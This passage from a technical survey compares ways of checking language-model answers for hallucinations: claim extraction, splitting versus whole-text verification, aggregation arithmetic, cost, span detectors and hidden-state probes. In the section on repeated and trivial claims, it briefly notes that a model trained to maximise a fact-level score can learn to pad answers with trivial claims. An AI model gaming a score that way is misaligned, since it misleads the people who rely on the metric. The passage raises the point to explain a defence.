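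Three of the paper's authors also rated the extractions without knowing which method produced them. FActScore's prompt scored near zero on avoiding overlap between claims, and some of the claims it produced were trivial, such as "12 Feb. 2025 is a date".

### The rule-based entry in Peerify

*Peerify* (Daghighfarsoodeh, Ebrahimi and colleagues, 2026) checks whether reviewers' statements about a scientific paper are supported by the paper itself. It tested five extractors on reviews from two machine-learning conferences. All five are language models, so the results don't show how rule-based extractors compare with learned ones. *Peerify* appears to include a rule-based extractor because it describes one of the five, FENICE, as relying on dependency parsing and semantic role labelling, which identifies who did what to whom. FENICE's own paper describes no such method, and its extractor is either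 GPT-3.5 or the distilled T5 model. *Peerify* probably used the T5 version, since it lists FENICE as open-weight and timed it on the team's own graphics card.

| Extractor | Precision | Recall | F1 | Median seconds per review |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FENICE | 0.872 | 0.538 | 0.665 | 2.0 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.889 | 0.587 | 0.707 | 8.2 |
| Gemma | 0.868 | 0.762 | 0.811 | 21.8 |
| o4-mini | 0.990 | 0.817 | 0.895 | 9.6 |
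| GPT-5-mini | 0.994 | 0.849 | 0.915 | 24.4 |

They do show how a small distilled model performs on unfamiliar text. FENICE's T5 model was by far the fastest, but it missed almost half of the claims in peer reviews, possibly because it was trained on news summaries. The scores of the two OpenAI models are less certain because one of them is being compared with its own output. The paper says in one place that o4-mini wrote the reference claims and in another that GPT-5-mini did.

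Daghighfarsoodeh and colleagues chose Qwen3-4B to extract claims for their benchmark, although Gemma had a higher F1. Gemma wrote 2,464 claims to Qwen3-4B's 923, but its claims were less often atomic (0.38 against 0.45, out of 1) and less often understandable alone (0.33 against 0.52). They argue that a badly written claim is worse than a missing one, because it corrupts the verdict rather than only reducing coverage. That makes sense for a benchmark, whose builders can choose what to include, but a hallucination checker that misses a claim may also miss an error.

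### Checking a model's claims with rules

Rules can also correct what a language model has extracted. In *CREDENCE* (2026), Tran, Mai and Le have a language model write the claims and then run three checks:

- *Atomicity.* A parser looks for claims that contain two clauses, each with its own subject and verb, or certain subordinate clauses.
- *Names and numbers.* Search patterns and a name-recognition program list the people, organisations, places, dates and amounts in the sentence. Each has to appear in at least one claim.
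- *Repetition.* The program compares the claims' embeddings and looks for near-duplicates.

If a claim fails, the program splits it at the clause boundary, adds the missing name or number to the most closely related claim, or deletes the duplicate. If this doesn't solve the problem, the language model rewrites the claims once.

The second check could catch an extractor that silently corrects an error. If the sentence about the band has 1983 and the claim has 1982, the program will find that 1983 is missing from the claim. The repair may not work as well, since adding the missing date could produce a claim with both years.

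The first check carries a different risk, that of separating a claim from its condition. Conditions are often subordinate clauses, so the rule may flag "Customers get a full refund if they cancel within a week". Splitting that claim at the clause boundary would leave "Customers get a full refund", the kind of overstatement that TriQua's qualifiers are meant to prevent.

Tran and colleagues report that the rules removed between 47% and 100% of the atomicity violations without making the claims less similar to the reference claims. A large reduction is expected, because the same rules define the violations and repair them. They also prove that, with a perfect parser, rule-based repair never increases the number of violations and always ends. They show by a counterexample that this isn't true of repair by a language model, which can create new compound claims while splitting old ones. In a sample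 of 200 claims, the real parser wrongly flagged 4%, compared with 19% for a simple search for words such as "and" and "because".

### Strengths and weaknesses

| | Rules on a parse | Language model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Predictability | Same parse, same output | May vary between runs and model versions |
| Invented content | Almost no new words, but may combine words wrongly | May add, change or correct details |
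| Coverage | Misses what the grammar doesn't express | Depends on the examples or training data |
| Fluency | Often fragments | Full sentences |

HallDetect tries to copy a model's claims word for word, aiming to be as faithful as a rule-based extractor while keeping the fluency of a language model. Predictability matters most to people who want to compare scores over time. Daghighfarsoodeh and colleagues prefer an open-weight extractor partly because a company can change or withdraw a model it offers only through its servers.

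Rule-based extractors could carry over to other languages fairly easily. PredPatt works with Universal Dependencies, a scheme that describes grammar in the same terms for many languages, so in principle it needs only a parser for each new language. CREDENCE's name recognition, however, uses an English model. Language models can extract claims in any language they handle well, but Wanner et al. and Magomere et al. tested theirs almost entirely on English.

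Parsing should also be faster than generating text, because a parser doesn't write claims one word at a time. But the timings for RefChecker and Peerify cover only language models. A rule-based extractor also loses much of its advantage if a language model has to rewrite every fragment before the verifier can use it.

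## When does splitting a text into facts make the verdict worse?

Splitting makes the verdict on a whole text worse when it adds more mistakes than it removes. Short claims are usually easier to verify, but the extractor or the verifier can make a mistake on each one. In the experiments so far, splitting tends to make the verdict worse when the verifier is strong, the text is short, or a single failed claim is enough to reject the text.

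### How small errors add up

Under the worst-verdict rule, a correct answer passes only if the verifier accepts every fact in it. If the verifier wrongly rejects a share $e$ of true facts, and its mistakes are independent of one another, the probability that it wrongly flags an answer with $n$ true facts is

$$1 - (1 - e)^n.$$

With $e = 0.05$ and $n = 20$, this is $1 - 0.95^{20}$, or 64%.

| True facts in the answer | Verifier rejects 1% of true facts | Verifier rejects 5% of true facts |
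| --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 5% | 23% |
| 20 | 18% | 64% |
| 35 | 30% | 83% |

A verifier that reads the whole answer makes only one decision, so it could wrongly flag 30% of correct answers and still wrongly flag fewer of them than a fact-level checker that correctly accepts 95% of true facts.

In practice, a verifier's mistakes are rarely independent. If a search returns a page about the wrong person, the verifier may reject many of the true facts in that answer. Suppose this happens to one answer in ten, and the verifier rejects 32% of the true facts in those answers and 2% in the others. It still rejects 5% of true facts on average, but the checker now wrongly flags about 40% of answers with 20 true facts, compared with 64% if the mistakes were independent. If the verifier always rejected either all the facts in an answer or none, the checker would wrongly flag 5% of these answers.

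A softer rule also reduces false alarms. If a checker flags an answer only when at least two facts fail, the 64% drops to 26%, again assuming independent mistakes. The cost is that it misses more errors. Suppose one of the 20 facts is false and the verifier catches 80% of false facts. The strict rule flags 92% of such answers, while the two-failure rule flags only 55%. (The 92% includes some luck, because in 12% of cases the verifier misses the false fact and rejects a true one.)

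With the average rule, false alarms don't accumulate, so a correct answer scores 95% on average, however long it is. But one false fact in 20 also lowers the score by 5 points, so the score can't reliably distinguish an answer with one error from a correct answer.

### Two results that seemed to conflict

The paper that introduced WiCE, a 2023 dataset of claims from Wikipedia, found that splitting claims improved an entailment model's results, according to *Decomposition Dilemmas* (Hu, Long and Wang, 2024). *MiniCheck* (Tang, Laban and Durrett, 2024) then tried the same splitting prompt on several datasets, with two to four facts per claim, and found no consistent gain. GPT-4's performance hardly changed, and the specialised verifiers had mixed results. The *MiniCheck* paper recommends against splitting until it clearly improves accuracy.

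The teams used different verifiers, which could explain the disagreement. The aggregation rule may also have mattered. *MiniCheck* accepts a claim only if every fact passes, while WiCE's method takes the *harmonic mean* of the facts' scores, which is more forgiving. For $n$ facts with scores $s_1, \dots, s_n$ between 0 and 1, it is

$$H = \frac{n}{\sum_{i=1}^{n} 1/s_i}.$$

If three facts score 0.95 and one scores 0.1, the result is 0.30, which fails a threshold of 0.5. With 19 facts at 0.95 and one at 0.1, the result is 0.67, which passes. But a score very close to zero can still fail a text with 20 facts. If the low score were 0.01, the result would be 0.17.

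### Verifier strength

Hu, Long and Wang set out to explain such conflicts. They used 382 claims from WiCE, 400 political claims, 184 ChatGPT answers from the FELM benchmark and 396 answers from Bing Chat. GPT-4o mini split the texts with the prompts from VeriScore, WiCE and FActScore. The checker then searched for evidence on each resulting claim, scored it and combined each text's scores by harmonic mean. For comparison, it also searched for evidence on each whole text and scored it. The table gives balanced accuracy.

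| Texts | Verifier | Whole text | VeriScore | WiCE | FActScore |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| WiCE claims | AlignScore | 54.8 | 52.2 | 56.3 | 56.9 |
| WiCE claims | MiniCheck | 80.0 | 74.7 | 76.8 | 71.1 |
| ChatGPT answers | AlignScore | 50.9 | 56.1 | 51.0 | 54.5 |
| ChatGPT answers | MiniCheck | 56.8 | 59.0 | 58.8 | 56.3 |
| ChatGPT answers | GPT-4o mini | 65.3 | 67.3 | 64.4 | 57.9 |
| Bing Chat answers | AlignScore | 50.2 | 51.8 | 54.6 | 53.0 |
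| Bing Chat answers | MiniCheck | 52.2 | 56.9 | 50.5 | 50.7 |
| Bing Chat answers | GPT-4o mini | 54.6 | 54.2 | 55.9 | 49.6 |

Hu, Long and Wang conclude that splitting generally helps weak verifiers and harms strong ones. With the political claims included, splitting raised the balanced accuracy of AlignScore, the weakest verifier, in 11 of 12 comparisons, but did so in only 3 of 12 for MiniCheck and 3 of 9 for GPT-4o mini. However, AlignScore never got above 57%, so its verdicts were still of little use after splitting.

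The paper also reports large F1 gains for MiniCheck, such as from 48.1 to between 67.5 and 68.1 on the ChatGPT answers. These gains are misleading because F1 here measures how well the checker finds *correct* answers. Correct answers make up 54% of the set, so accepting every answer would score 70.0.

On the Bing Chat answers, FActScore's prompt produced 58 claims per answer, and splitting had opposite effects on the two stronger verifiers. GPT-4o mini accepted 84% of correct answers when it checked them whole, but only 17% after splitting. The false-alarm problem from the arithmetic above thus appeared even with the softer harmonic mean. MiniCheck's acceptance rate for correct answers rose from 23% to 87%, but it also accepted far more of the incorrect answers, so its balanced accuracy fell slightly.

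How the verifiers read evidence may explain this better than how strong they are. MiniCheck and AlignScore compared a text with each search result separately and kept the highest score. A single result will rarely support a whole 350-token answer, but it may well support one short claim. GPT-4o mini read all the results together, so splitting had less room to help.

### Extraction errors

To find out what goes wrong in extraction, Hu, Long and Wang looked at cases where the verdict on the whole text was right but splitting the text made it wrong. They found four types of error. The examples are shortened versions of theirs.

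| Error | Text | Extracted claim |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Missing context | France cancelled the visas of 183 Pakistanis because of Imran Khan's criticism of Macron. | France cancelled the visas of 183 Pakistanis. |
| Ambiguity | Robert Koch discovered the bacterium that causes tuberculosis in 1882. | Someone discovered the bacterium in 1882. |
| Over-splitting | As an AI language model, I can't predict whether an aircraft will succeed. | I am an AI language model. |
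| Changed meaning | Ferdinand Marcos and José Rizal founded the World Bank. | Ferdinand Marcos did not found the World Bank. |

In the World Bank example, the extractor replaced a false statement with a true one, so the checker would miss an absurd error. HallDetect copies text word for word to try to prevent this.

GPT-4o then counted the error types in all four collections. FActScore's prompt mostly over-split, while VeriScore's more often left out context. On a sample of 100 extractions, people agreed with GPT-4o 83% of the time.

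Having a model review and repair the facts extracted with FActScore's prompt raised balanced accuracy on the ChatGPT answers from 57.9% to 67.0%, with GPT-4o mini as the verifier. This was slightly above the 65.3% for checking whole answers. VeriScore's prompt gained only about a point. The reviewing model could also decide that a text needed no splitting, so some of the improvement may come from splitting less.

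### Text length

Hu, Long and Wang describe the trade-off with a simple formula. Let $A(k)$ be the verifier's accuracy on a text of complexity $k$, where $k_o$ is the complexity of the original text and $k_d$ that of the claims. Let $e_r$ be the error rate from searching once, and $E$ the combined error rate from extraction and repeated searches. The change in accuracy from splitting is

$$\Delta = A(k_d)(1 - E) - A(k_o)(1 - e_r).$$

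As an invented example, suppose splitting raises a weak verifier's accuracy from 60% to 80% and a strong one's from 90% to 93%, with $E$ = 10% and $e_r$ = 5%. After accounting for these error rates, the weak verifier improves from 57% to 72%, while the strong one drops from 85.5% to 83.7%. Hu, Long and Wang didn't measure the error rates, so the formula shows how their results could arise but can't predict them.

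They also tested longer texts by adding the preceding sentences to each WiCE claim. MiniCheck's balanced accuracy on unsplit texts fell from 80.0% to 55.5%. Splitting the longer texts gave between 55.6% and 56.5%, so it no longer lowered accuracy, but it raised it by at most one percentage point. They kept the original labels even though an added sentence could itself be unsupported, which may explain part of the fall.

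In a finer test, GPT-4o split 3,000 combinations of one to nine Bing Chat sentences into a fixed number of claims. For single sentences, F1 fell from 0.94 without splitting to 0.85 with nine claims. For nine sentences, it rose from 0.62 without splitting to 0.73 with six claims, then fell back to 0.62 with nine. For long texts, Hu, Long and Wang suggest extracting fewer claims than there are sentences. FActScore's prompt instead produces about four claims per sentence from ChatGPT's biographies.

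### When the evidence is already supplied

TriQua, which extracts triples with qualifiers, was designed to avoid losing context, but it did worse than direct verification when Liu and colleagues tested it on CLEARFACTS, a collection of 1,590 short claims with evidence supplied. The table gives macro-F1 scores, and in each row the same model extracts and verifies.

| Model | Direct verification | TriQua | VeriScore | RefChecker |
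| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 86.2 | 85.9 | 83.6 | 81.1 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 87.6 | 83.5 | 82.5 | 81.5 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 86.2 | 82.7 | 82.3 | 78.4 |
| GLM-5 | 83.7 | 81.9 | 81.6 | 78.5 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 86.2 | 82.3 | 82.2 | 76.3 |

With all five models, direct verification scored higher than the best splitting method, by 0.3 to 4.1 points. RefChecker's plain triples scored lowest every time. On claims that require linking several facts, VeriScore's full sentences did better than TriQua.

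Liu and colleagues traced the gap mainly to TriQua rejecting supported claims. With Qwen3.5-122B, where the gap was largest, direct verification accepted 80.8% of the supported claims and TriQua accepted 73.4%. Both rejected about 96% of the unsupported claims.

Liu and colleagues then examined 50 claims that the dataset and direct verification treated as supported but TriQua rejected. They found that TriQua had been too strict in 20 cases, for example by rejecting a reasonable paraphrase, and that only four involved a faulty extraction. In another 23, they judged the claim flawed, for instance because it overstated the evidence, so TriQua may have been right and the label wrong. If so, TriQua's real disadvantage is smaller than the scores suggest. It's hard to say how much smaller, because they were judging their own system and didn't examine cases in which direct verification disagreed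 with the label.

CLEARFACTS also favours direct verification because its claims are short and checkers don't have to search for evidence, so splitting a claim in order to search separately for each part brings no benefit. *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification* (2026) supports this explanation. In its experiments, splitting helped when each part of a claim came with its own matching evidence, but didn't help and sometimes did harm when every part came with the same evidence for the whole claim.

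### Splitting the answer or the reference

Comparisons of splitting and direct verification often change the prompt as well. Zhang (2026), in *Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels*, gave every method the same inputs and similarly detailed instructions, though the length of the output could vary. A single call to a language model had to label an answer supported, partially supported or unsupported by a reference. Zhang compared four ways of doing this:

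- split the answer into claims and check each one against the reference
- judge the answer whole, with a list of criteria that includes completeness
- split the *reference* into claims and check whether the answer covers each one
- split both

Three datasets, TruthfulQA, ASQA and QAMPARI, each had 200 questions with two answers per question. One answer was an exact copy of the reference. In TruthfulQA, the other answer was a common misconception. In ASQA and QAMPARI, the other answer contained only half of the reference's answers, and the correct label was "partially supported". The table shows the range of accuracy across Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-4.1 and Gemini Flash Lite.

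| Method | TruthfulQA | ASQA | QAMPARI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Split the answer | 96.3–97.8% | 55.0–77.8% | 92.8–97.5% |
| Judge whole | 93.0–97.0% | 69.8–85.0% | 99.3–99.8% |
| Split the reference | 95.5–98.5% | 86.8–97.5% | 99.5–99.8% |
| Split both | 96.8–98.0% | 75.5–90.0% | 98.3–99.3% |

Splitting the answer did badly on ASQA because a list of its claims doesn't show what it left out. GPT-4.1 recognised only 16% of the incomplete answers this way, but 87% when it split the reference instead. The first prompt for splitting answers didn't mention completeness, but adding it didn't improve results on a sample of 50 answers.

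An answer that leaves something out isn't necessarily hallucinated, so ASQA and QAMPARI are weak tests of hallucination checking. TruthfulQA is more relevant because its wrong answers are false. On TruthfulQA, splitting the answer was at least as accurate as judging it whole for every model, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, which Zhang tested only with these two methods. The difference was statistically significant for Sonnet and Gemini. Zhang also labelled 60 answers by hand and accepted nine ASQA answers that were correct but incomplete. With those labels, splitting the answer gave one or two more correct verdicts than judging it whole for each of the three models in the table.

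The study also can't show how false alarms accumulate. Its supported answers are exact copies of the reference, so a judge has little reason to reject any of their claims. The model also chooses the final label itself, and no rule requires it to reject an answer because of one doubtful claim.

### Learning how finely to split

If the best level of splitting depends on the verifier, a program could learn it. Lu, Ziems and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Decomposition for Optimal Claim Verification*, call their version *dynamic decomposition*. They define a claim's *atomicity* as

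$$\text{atomicity} = \log_2(\text{number of facts}),$$

so a claim with one fact has atomicity 0 and one with four facts has atomicity 2. (Despite the name, a higher number means a *less* atomic claim.) They built claims of different sizes by joining FActScore's atomic facts in pairs, then joining the results in pairs, up to 16 facts.

A verifier's confidence can be measured as the absolute difference between the probabilities it gives to "true" and "false". By this measure, when given retrieved passages, Llama 3 8B was most confident about claims with one fact, while a T5 model trained on FActScore's data was most confident about claims with four. An extractor designed to always produce single-fact claims would therefore suit Llama but not T5.

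Dynamic decomposition adds a small neural network between the extractor and the verifier, both of which stay unchanged. The network predicts whether each claim should be split in two, and this repeats on the new claims until none are split. In training, the reward for a split is the change in the verifier's average confidence. If confidence in a claim is 0.5, and its two parts get 0.8 and 0.6, the reward is 0.2. This requires no human labels, but it also rewards splits that make the verifier more confident in a wrong verdict.

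Lu and colleagues report that their method raised confidence by 0.07 and accuracy by 0.12 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1. The accuracy gain applies only to claims from PerplexityAI with two or four facts. They call the change in accuracy negligible for ChatGPT's claims of the same sizes, but in their results, accuracy averaged over the six ChatGPT settings was about 0.11 lower than the average of the four competing methods. For claims with four facts and retrieved evidence, it was 0.65, compared with 0.81 to 0.89 for the others.

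Lu and colleagues blame the verifier, which they consider too weak for ChatGPT's more complex claims. I think there is a simpler explanation. On claims with four facts, several competing methods have exactly the same accuracy, 0.835 on ChatGPT's claims and 0.392 on PerplexityAI's. This would happen if the verifier rejected every claim, and most of ChatGPT's were false while most of PerplexityAI's were true. A method that merely led the verifier to accept more claims would then gain accuracy on PerplexityAI's claims and lose it on ChatGPT's. Magomere and colleagues reward their extractor based on both the verifier's feedback and a quality checklist.

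### Repeated and trivial claims

With the average rule, splitting can also make a bad text look good. Suppose an answer about the politician Paul Kruger makes four substantial claims, two of them false, and scores 50%. If the extractor adds six trivial claims, such as "Kruger existed" and "Kruger was a person", the score rises to 8/10, or 80%. Repeating a true claim also raises the score, and repeating a false one lowers it. With the worst-verdict rule, extra claims can't improve the verdict.

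Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) show in *Core* that popular fact-level scores often rate obvious or repetitive texts too highly. This matters most when developers train a model to maximise such a score, because the model can learn to pad its answers. The Core filter passes only a set of informative claims from the extractor to the verifier.

To judge how informative a claim is, Core compares it with a prepared set $\mathcal{H}$ of nearly empty statements about the topic, such as "Kruger is a person" or "Kruger exists". Lu and colleagues, who borrow this measure for their own network, describe it in terms of the probability that one of these statements entails the claim. The information in a claim $c$ is then

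$$I(c) = -\log \max_{h \in \mathcal{H}} P(c \mid h).$$

With natural logarithms, "Kruger existed" scores 0.05 if the best match entails it with a probability of 0.95. "Kruger was a religious man" scores at least 3.9 if no statement entails it with a probability above 0.02. Jiang and colleagues report that several fact-level scores became harder to inflate with repetitive or uninformative text once they added Core. But the filter can't correct a wrong verdict on the claims it keeps.

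### The verdict and the location of the error

Most of these experiments score only the verdict on the whole text, which doesn't show a user what to correct. In the earlier example, an answer has 20 facts, one of them false, and the verifier catches 80% of false facts and wrongly rejects 5% of true ones. On average it flags 1.75 facts, 0.8 of them correctly. More than half of its flags are wrong, and it would also flag most answers that contain no errors. But a user with the list of flagged facts has only about two to look up, instead of the 20 they would have to check if they knew only that the answer was wrong.

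Direct verification can judge a whole answer better and still be worse at finding the error. In tests of RT4CHART, a single prompt came close to the fact-level checker on whole answers but found far fewer of the wrong words. *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification* leaves open whether verdicts on separate claims would help journalists and other fact-checkers find missing evidence and disputed claims, or just give them more to read.

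## What does fact-level checking cost?

How much time and compute fact-level checking takes depends mainly on the number of claims, because most checkers search for evidence and run the verifier separately for each one. *VeriFastScore* reports that VeriScore, the slower checker it imitates, on average extracts 23 claims from a 14-sentence answer and takes about 100 seconds to check them.

| Step | How often it runs | Calls in VeriScore |
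| --- | --- | --- |
| Extraction | Once per sentence | 14 |
| Rewriting | Once per claim, in checkers that do it separately | 0 |
| Retrieval | At least once per claim | 23 |
| Verification | Once per claim | 23 |

Suppose an answer has $s$ sentences and $n$ claims, and each claim needs $r$ calls for rewriting, $q$ for retrieval and $v$ for verification. The total is then

$$\text{calls} = s + n(r + q + v).$$

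VeriScore needs 14 + 23 × 2 = 60 calls. SAFE needs far more because, according to *EAVer*, it can make 13 calls for a single claim: two to rewrite the claim and judge its relevance, ten to write and run five searches, and one for the verdict.

Splitting text into finer claims adds work to every later step. Magomere and colleagues report the number of claims per text partly as a measure of this work. In their tests, a checker that used FActScore's prompt would run nearly three times as many verifications as one that used VeriScore's.

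### Counting calls when there is no reference

Checkers that compare an answer with further samples don't search, but they may have to check every fact against every sample. Suppose an answer has 8 sentences and 24 facts, which is close to the average for the GPT-3 biographies, and the checker uses 20 samples. The formulas from Sawczyn and colleagues give these counts:

| Method | Extraction calls | Checks | Total |
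| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SelfCheckGPT, prompt version | 0 | 8 × 20 = 160 | 160 |
| FactSelfCheck, sample texts | 2 + 8 = 10 | 24 × 20 = 480 | 490 |
| FactSelfCheck, model reads sample graphs | 2 + 8 + 20 = 30 | 24 × 20 = 480 | 510 |
| FactSelfCheck, frequency | 2 + 8 + 20 = 30 | 0 | 30 |

FactSelfCheck uses two calls to list the entities and relations, then one per sentence to write the triples. The two versions that compare graphs need another call for each sample. All four methods also have to generate the 20 samples, a step the table leaves out.

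The frequency version needs the fewest calls, but its calls are longer, and it was the least accurate of the three on these biographies. A check produces one word, while an extraction call writes out all the triples in a sample, and generating a token usually costs more than reading one. But the checks reread the same samples many times. If each sample has 185 tokens, like the average biography, 480 checks read about 89,000 tokens of sample text, while SelfCheckGPT's 160 checks read about 30,000. The instructions in each prompt add to both figures.

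### One pass instead of sixty calls

VeriFastScore replaces VeriScore's 37 extraction and verification calls with one. It searches Google with each sentence of the answer, then puts the answer and all the search snippets, about 186 on average, into a single prompt. From this prompt, a trained version of Llama 3.1 8B lists the answer's claims and labels each one supported or unsupported.

The team had VeriScore check about 9,000 answers, then trained the model to produce the same claims and labels. In the first stage, the model received the evidence VeriScore had found for each claim. In the second, 40% of the evidence came from searches with whole sentences, which is how the checker searches when in use. Training took one to two days on four A100 GPUs.

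| Average per answer | VeriScore | VeriFastScore |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Searches | 23 | 14 |
| Price of searches | $0.017 | $0.011 |
| Time for retrieval | 21.4 s | 13.5 s |
| Time for extraction and verification | 83.0 s | 9.5 s |

*VeriFastScore* reports an overall speed-up of 6.6 times, but these average times give about 4.5. The higher figure may be an average of the speed-ups for individual answers. Retrieval now takes more than half of the total time, so running fewer searches would save more time than using a faster model.

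VeriFastScore's scores had a Pearson correlation with VeriScore's of 0.80 for individual answers and 0.94 for the average scores of 12 language models. That makes it a reasonable substitute for VeriScore when ranking models. It is weaker at locating errors, because it gave the same label to only 66% of VeriScore's claims, labelled 18% differently and missed 15%. GPT-4o, given the same task and three worked examples, reached a correlation of only 0.33.

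The paper's first author also checked 401 claims from 21 answers by hand, because VeriFastScore can agree with VeriScore and still be wrong. About 8.5% of the claims had the wrong label, and in three-quarters of these cases VeriFastScore accepted an unsupported claim. VeriFastScore also missed claims in 29% of the answers. In half of those, it extracted claims only from the last few sentences, so a user would get no warning about errors near the beginning.

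One search per sentence may find worse evidence than one search per claim. The correlation was 0.80 with evidence from sentence searches and 0.87 with evidence from claim searches. However, VeriScore's labels also come from claim searches, which favours that evidence, and the two figures cover different sets of answers.

### Grouping claims

Batching means handling several claims in one call. If FactSelfCheck checked all 24 facts against each sample at once, its 480 checks would take only 20 calls. Sawczyn and colleagues leave batching to future work, so its effect on their method's accuracy is unknown.

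*MedSNIP* (Iqbal, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) measured how much money grouping saves. The system merges related facts from medical answers into "snippets", such as a laboratory value and its normal range. This left 73% fewer units to verify, but verification costs fell by only 54% because snippets are longer than atomic facts. Grouping also requires a second extraction call for each answer. With GPT-5.4 as the extractor, this call cost more than grouping saved, so the whole procedure was 19.1% more expensive than checking atomic facts. With GPT-OSS-20B, a small open-weight model, the procedure was 34.1% cheaper than checking atomic facts.

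Grouping also changed the verdicts. With GPT-5.4 as the verifier, F1 for finding false claims rose from 0.32 with atomic facts to 0.43 with automatically generated snippets. Four of the five other verifiers did worse with these snippets than with atomic facts.

EAVer instead groups claims about the same entity. If the model is highly confident about every claim in a group, it judges them from memory. Otherwise it searches for evidence on the whole group and writes a short summary, which it can reuse for later claims. The table comes from *EAVer*, which reran the older checkers with GPT-4.1. The number of searches is an average over two datasets, while the macro-F1 is for one of them, the human-annotated FaStFact-Bench.

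| Checker | Searches per answer | Macro-F1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SAFE | 106.9 | 62.10 |
| FIRE, which searches until it can decide on a claim | 37.7 | 69.32 |
| FActScore | 35.9 | 64.58 |
| VeriScore | 19.2 | 60.89 |
| VeriFastScore | 15.6 | 64.99 |
| EAVer, with Qwen3-8B | 3.1 | 74.05 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, one call | 0 | 72.21 |

Grouping made EAVer cheaper to run on FaStFact-Bench without making its verdicts worse. Without grouping, EAVer needed 6.4 searches per answer instead of 4.1, produced nearly twice as much text and scored about 2 points lower.

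In the last row, a strong model that read each answer once, without searching, scored higher than all five older pipelines. But it accepted 42% of the unsupported claims, compared with 36% for EAVer. The comparison counts only verdicts on claims that match one in the benchmark's list, so missing a claim doesn't lower a checker's macro-F1.

### Smaller verifiers

A smaller verifier needs less compute to check each claim, just as the small extractor trained for RefChecker cut extraction time to a fifth of GPT-4's. In Cattan and colleagues' tests, the small verifier MiniCheck performed almost as well as GPT-4o. Magomere and colleagues used a 7-billion-parameter version to train their extractor because it was accurate and needed little compute.

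These verifiers were given the evidence. In the main tests by Iqbal and colleagues, verifiers had to judge medical claims from memory. On human-written snippets, Llama 3.1 8B reached an F1 of 0.28 and GPT-5.4 reached 0.43. A small model may be good enough to compare a claim with a passage, but it does poorly when it has to judge the claim from memory.

### Sentences first, facts second

A checker could also judge whole sentences first and extract facts only from the suspect ones. In the example with 8 sentences, 24 facts and 20 samples, the first stage takes 160 checks. If it flags a share $p$ of the sentences, and these contain the same share of the facts, the second stage needs $2 + 8p$ extraction calls and $480p$ checks. The total is

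$$160 + (2 + 8p) + 480p = 162 + 488p,$$

compared with 490 for checking every fact. The method therefore saves calls only if the first stage flags fewer than about two-thirds of the sentences. If 22% of them are suspect, the error rate in FavaMultiSamples, it needs about 269 calls. At the 73% in the GPT-3 biographies, it needs 518, more than checking everything.

It would also miss any false fact in a sentence that passes the first stage. The loss can be roughly estimated from the error counts in Sawczyn and colleagues. Of the 3,705 false facts, sentence scores missed 202 and fact scores missed 175, so a combination would miss between 202 and 377, depending on how many they both missed. It would wrongly flag no more true facts than fact scores alone.

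*EAVer* tests a related idea, since its model searches only when it is unsure of a claim. Removing this confidence test raised searches on FaStFact-Bench from 4.1 to 7.7 per answer and lowered macro-F1 by about 2 points. EAVer extracts every claim before deciding which ones need a search, so this doesn't show how well sentence verdicts would work as a filter. Confidence was also an imperfect filter, since 15% of the verdicts on high-confidence claims in the other dataset were wrong.

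### Marking the wrong words directly

A *span detector* marks the words in an answer that it predicts are wrong, without first extracting claims. *Fine-grained Hallucination Detection and Editing for Language Models* (2024) introduced one called FAVA. It retrieves documents for the whole answer, and then a trained language model reproduces the answer with each error marked, classified and, if possible, corrected. The team trained the model on synthetic errors because ChatGPT did poorly at this task when only prompted.

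*FRED* (2025) later found that a trained version of Phi-4, a small language model, outperformed OpenAI's o3 on FAVA's data for every type of error. o3's F1 was 89.7 for detecting that there was an error and 67.2 for identifying wrong entities.

*LettuceDetect* (Kovács and Recski, 2025) uses a much smaller model, whose larger version has 396 million parameters. The model reads the source, question and answer together and estimates the probability that each token of the answer is unsupported. It then joins neighbouring tokens with probabilities above 0.5 into a marked passage. It processes 30 to 60 examples per second on one GPU, but it doesn't have to search because it is given the source. The table gives its F1 on RAGTruth, a dataset of 18,000 answers in which annotators marked the unsupported words.

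| Method | Whole answers | Marked words |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4 Turbo, prompted | 63.4 | 28.3 |
| Llama 2 13B, trained | 78.7 | 52.7 |
| LettuceDetect | 79.2 | 58.9 |

LettuceDetect found 54% of the text labeled as hallucinated overall, but only 35% in summaries. In Yu and colleagues' later test with more thorough labels, it found only about half as much unsupported text as RT4CHART, though it also wrongly flagged fewer correct words. LettuceDetect was trained on RAGTruth's original labels, which missed many errors, so it may have learned to miss similar ones.

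A span detector also needs training data for each new language. To add Danish and Icelandic, *A multilingual hallucination benchmark* (2026) used a language model to write false answers with the wrong words already marked.

### Finding false entities in a model's internal states

Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, look for false names, dates and citations while a model is still writing. They use a *probe*, a small classifier that reads the model's *hidden state*, the list of numbers it computes internally for each token. For a token with hidden state $\mathbf{h}_i$, the probability that it belongs to a false entity is

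$$p_i = \sigma(\mathbf{w}^{\top}\mathbf{h}_i + b),$$

where training sets the weights $\mathbf{w}$ and the constant $b$, and $\sigma$ converts the result to a number between 0 and 1. An entity gets the highest score of any of its tokens, because in a phrase like "born in 2002" the error may lie only in the last digits.

The probe uses hidden states that the model already computes, so running it adds almost no computation. The main expense is the training data, about 25,000 answers. Claude Sonnet 4 labeled the entities in the long answers using web search. When Obeso and colleagues tested this labeling procedure on texts with 904 planted errors, it found 81% of the errors but wrongly flagged 16% of the unchanged entities.

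The accuracy measure is AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen false entity scores higher than a randomly chosen true one. Random guessing gives 0.5. On long answers by Llama 3.3 70B, the simple probe reached 0.87, and a version that also trains small additions to the language model reached 0.90. Semantic entropy, which samples several answers and measures how much their meanings differ, reached 0.71.

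At a threshold that wrongly flags 10% of true entities, the better probe found 72% of the false ones. In an answer with 40 entities, four of them false, it would flag about three of the false ones and about four true ones.

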